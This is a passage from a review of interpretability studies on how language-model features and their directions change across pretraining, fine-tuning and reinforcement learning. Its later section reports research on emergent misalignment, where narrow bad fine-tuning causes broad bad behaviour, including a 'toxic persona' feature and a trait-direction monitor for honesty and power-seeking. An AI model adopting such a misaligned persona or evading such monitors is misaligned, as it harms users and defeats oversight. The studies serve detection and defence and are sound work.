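| One for all checkpoints | 8,192 | 0.78 | 204 |
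| One for all checkpoints, wider | 24,576 | 0.92 | 287 |

The dictionary from the final checkpoint fails on early checkpoints. The separate dictionaries fit every checkpoint, but this is less impressive because they use more than 900 directions, and 768 independent directions are enough to rebuild any row exactly. The shared dictionary has as many parameters as the 32 separate ones combined and fits about as well with a fifth of the active features. This is evidence that many groupings of tokens last across checkpoints even though their directions change.

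The final dictionary fails early in training partly because some features were weak or missing then, not only because features have changed direction. In the wider shared dictionary, about 43 per cent of features are strong early and then fade, 50 per cent emerge late and 7 per cent stay strong throughout. These shares depend heavily on how He and colleagues set up the dictionary. Across their fits for Pythia-160M, the share of persistent features ranged from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent. In the much larger Pythia-6.9B, it was 98 per cent at both settings they tried.

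The features that fade early may not represent concepts. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary for Pythia-1B using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share of such features fell from 24 per cent to 0.02 per cent. They suggest that these features may reflect an early stage in which the model predicts tokens from their overall frequency. Some may just describe the random starting weights, which dominate the first few checkpoints.

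The study's evidence about re-encoding has two further limits. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation per token, shared across checkpoints, so the feature's continuity is partly an assumption of the design. Some movement of the directions may also have no effect on the model, because the scale of each hidden coordinate can shift between the output matrix and the normalisation step before it without changing any output. Rotating the toy model's hidden space has a similar lack of effect.

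### How suddenly the output matrix changes

Most of the reorganisation happens early. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how far feature directions rotate between checkpoints, and found that they peak together between about steps 500 and 1,600, around 1 per cent of the way through training. The peak fell in this window for 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries and in the next window for the other. Only two of the 32 checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, lie inside the window, so a jump within a few steps would look the same as a gradual change over several hundred.

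After step 10,000 the directions move smoothly. He and his colleagues tested the narrower Pythia-160M dictionary on eight checkpoints held out of training, using directions interpolated from the checkpoints on either side. The variance explained stayed within 0.011 of its value on the training checkpoints.

They also fitted new probes to the rows at each checkpoint to test whether the rows separate 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy in Pythia-160M rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.87 at the end of training. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000, so they form while the matrix is reorganising. The probes show that information about a category is present, but not whether it lies along the same direction as before.

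### Hidden states during pretraining

The output matrix is only the model's last step. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead trained crosscoders on hidden activations from pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more of the crosscoder's features went unused.

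One of their crosscoders covers Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. It contains a feature for singular nouns meaning "woman", with 55 per cent of the feature's effect on the model's output at the first checkpoint, 10 per cent at the second and 34 per cent at the third. The feature may have lost most of its influence and then regained it, or the crosscoder may have assigned the concept to other features at the middle checkpoint because the model encoded it differently there. Crosscoders trained on activations can link a feature to its effect on behaviour, which is impossible from weights alone, but they too rely on the assumption that a feature keeps its identity across checkpoints.

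He et al. compared fixed and refitted readouts more directly. After a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". At training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a newly fitted linear probe could tell from the last hidden vector whether the subject was singular or plural, with nearly perfect accuracy. The model's own output matrix was still at chance, as were the output matrices from all the other checkpoints they tried, which did not include the final one. By the end of training, the model's own matrix produced the correct verb for every such prompt.

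This result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a concept that persists while its encoding changes. The hidden state contained information about number at step 512, but matrices that could decode it later in training could not decode it then. The direction that encodes number may have changed, but there are other possible explanations. The output matrix has no adjustable cut-off, so a matrix that always favoured "is" would score 50 per cent even if it responded correctly to number. The early probe may also have relied on a simpler property, such as the form of the noun, that later layers converted into grammatical number.

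Pythia-1B gave a different result on the same kind of prompt. At step 1,000, accuracy was 80 per cent with the output matrix from that step and 92.5 per cent with the final matrix applied to the same hidden vectors. When He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, so the final matrix's original orientation suited the early hidden vectors. The model's hidden encoding of number probably changed little after step 1,000, and the output matrix moved to fit it.

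### Fine-tuning Gemma and CLIP

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, gives researchers a natural starting point at which to freeze a dictionary. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on different tasks. Three copies saw 2,000 examples each and the fourth saw 50. Chopra compared their hidden vectors before and after, first directly and then through a frozen dictionary of 262,144 features. The table gives the cosine similarity of the hidden vectors, followed by that of the dictionary's activations:

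| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

The dictionary's activations differ more than the hidden vectors do, especially in the late layer, but the gap is smaller than the high cosine similarity makes it seem. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of 16 degrees, which moves the tip of a vector by 28 per cent of its length. The dictionary can magnify that change, because a feature just above its threshold drops to zero after a small change in the vector.

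A large change in the activations also doesn't require any feature to change direction. Chopra took the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the hidden vectors, added them one at a time to the original model's hidden vectors, and found features that switched on or off. This test left the original model's encoding otherwise intact. Because Chopra never refitted the dictionary, the similarity scores can't distinguish between concepts that were lost, concepts whose directions changed, and concepts that only became more or less active.

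For the sentence task, similarity at layer 22 fell at every measurement, from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000. Chopra describes the decline as continuous, but 59 per cent of it happened before the first measurement, so an abrupt change at the start of fine-tuning would not have shown up.

The dictionary breaks down more completely in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the original model's image vectors and applied it after several kinds of fine-tuning:

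| Model | Variance left unexplained | Active features kept | Similarity to original geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to image vectors | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An unexplained variance above 1 means that the dictionary does worse than a constant guess. Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80 per cent of the model's concepts. This doesn't follow from the numbers, because the old dictionary would have failed in the same way if the model had kept all its concepts but moved their directions far enough.

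The last column rules out the possibility that ordinary fine-tuning only rotated the model's whole image space. It reports centered kernel alignment, one of the scores that ignore rotations but respond to overlaps. A rotation alone would score 1.00, but the score after ordinary fine-tuning is 0.40. The overlaps alone may have changed, or the strength of some features relative to others may have.

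The penalised model is easier to interpret. The old dictionary fits this model almost as well as it fits the original, but a third of the active features have changed. Most of that change must be in which features are active, since the old directions still describe the image vectors.

Morelli and colleagues then built a training method that penalises changes the old dictionary can't represent and discourages the model from activating features that were previously off for an image. It matched or beat the best existing methods on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and on altered versions of it. CLIP can therefore learn the new task without leaving its old directions, so the task doesn't require the large drift seen under ordinary fine-tuning.

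### Reinforcement learning with a fixed dictionary

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model from Alibaba, as it learned from rewards for correct mathematical answers. They pooled hidden vectors from 13 checkpoints, trained a single dictionary of 12,288 features on them and froze it. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, unlike in a crosscoder.

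The measured change was small. By step 600, the overlap between the active features and those of the original model had fallen from 1 to 0.72, and most of the large changes in strength were in about ten features. Many of the strengthened features mark formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

A feature that changed direction would be hard to recognise with this method. Because the pool includes late checkpoints, the dictionary could contain both the old and new directions, and the change would look like one feature fading while another grew. The dictionary also leaves about half the variance unexplained throughout (0.52 at the start and 0.54 at the end), so it could miss other changes.

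A steering experiment gives better evidence that the formatting features kept their directions during reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's hidden vectors, which raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5 to 19 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5 per cent. The directions evidently had much the same effect before training as after it, so greater activity along existing directions is enough to explain this part of the improvement.

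Du and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, and about 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened before step 50. They call the drift gradual, but as with Gemma, the measurements are too sparse to show whether most of the change was.

### Sudden turns and emergent misalignment

The most direct search for an abrupt turn comes from research on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that the weights turned suddenly as the behaviour changed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage*. They froze the model and trained a small add-on called an adapter, which in its simplest form reads the hidden state along one vector and writes to it along another.

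To detect turns, they compared each adapter vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later, by taking the cosine between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. The cosine spiked once, near step 200, but misalignment didn't change with it. The spike didn't recur when training continued on safe advice and then on risky advice again.

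Even a reproducible spike would be indirect evidence of re-encoding. The measure detects bends in a vector's path, but a vector's direction can change by a large angle even when its path is straight. An adapter's vector also may not point in the direction of any feature the model already had.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, in four models before fine-tuning, then tracked each model's average hidden vector along these fixed directions. A monitor using these seven measurements, calibrated on four datasets, missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints on three new datasets and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. The original directions thus stayed informative while adapters changed the models' behaviour, which would be unlikely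 if the directions' meaning had changed much.

When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the drift had levelled off by step 10. This rapid drift was along directions the researchers held fixed, so it doesn't show that any direction turned.

The speed at which a model recovers from misalignment is weak evidence about whether its original concepts survived. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the bad behaviour. A few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after only 40 examples, but most of the effect disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

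Some evidence suggests that limiting rotation during fine-tuning helps a model keep its abilities. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a penalty on rotating the dominant directions of each weight matrix. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics lowered its average score on other kinds of tests from 54.1 to 52.7 without the penalty, and to 53.4 with it. However, the penalty applies to directions of weight matrices, and each of these may mix many features.

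### Competition for space

In the toy model, encodings change because features compete for dimensions. When one feature takes space from others, it pushes them into a new arrangement. The nearest link to this in a language model is an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful features that overlap with it, in proportion to their similarity to it. This is interference rather than competition, because it can happen without changing the features' directions.

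None of these studies links a moving direction to that kind of competition. A study by He and colleagues did find that the timing of movement depends on how fast the output matrix learns, a cause unrelated to space. They trained small models of 31 million parameters on the same data in the same order, and varied only the output matrix's learning rate. The typical feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate.
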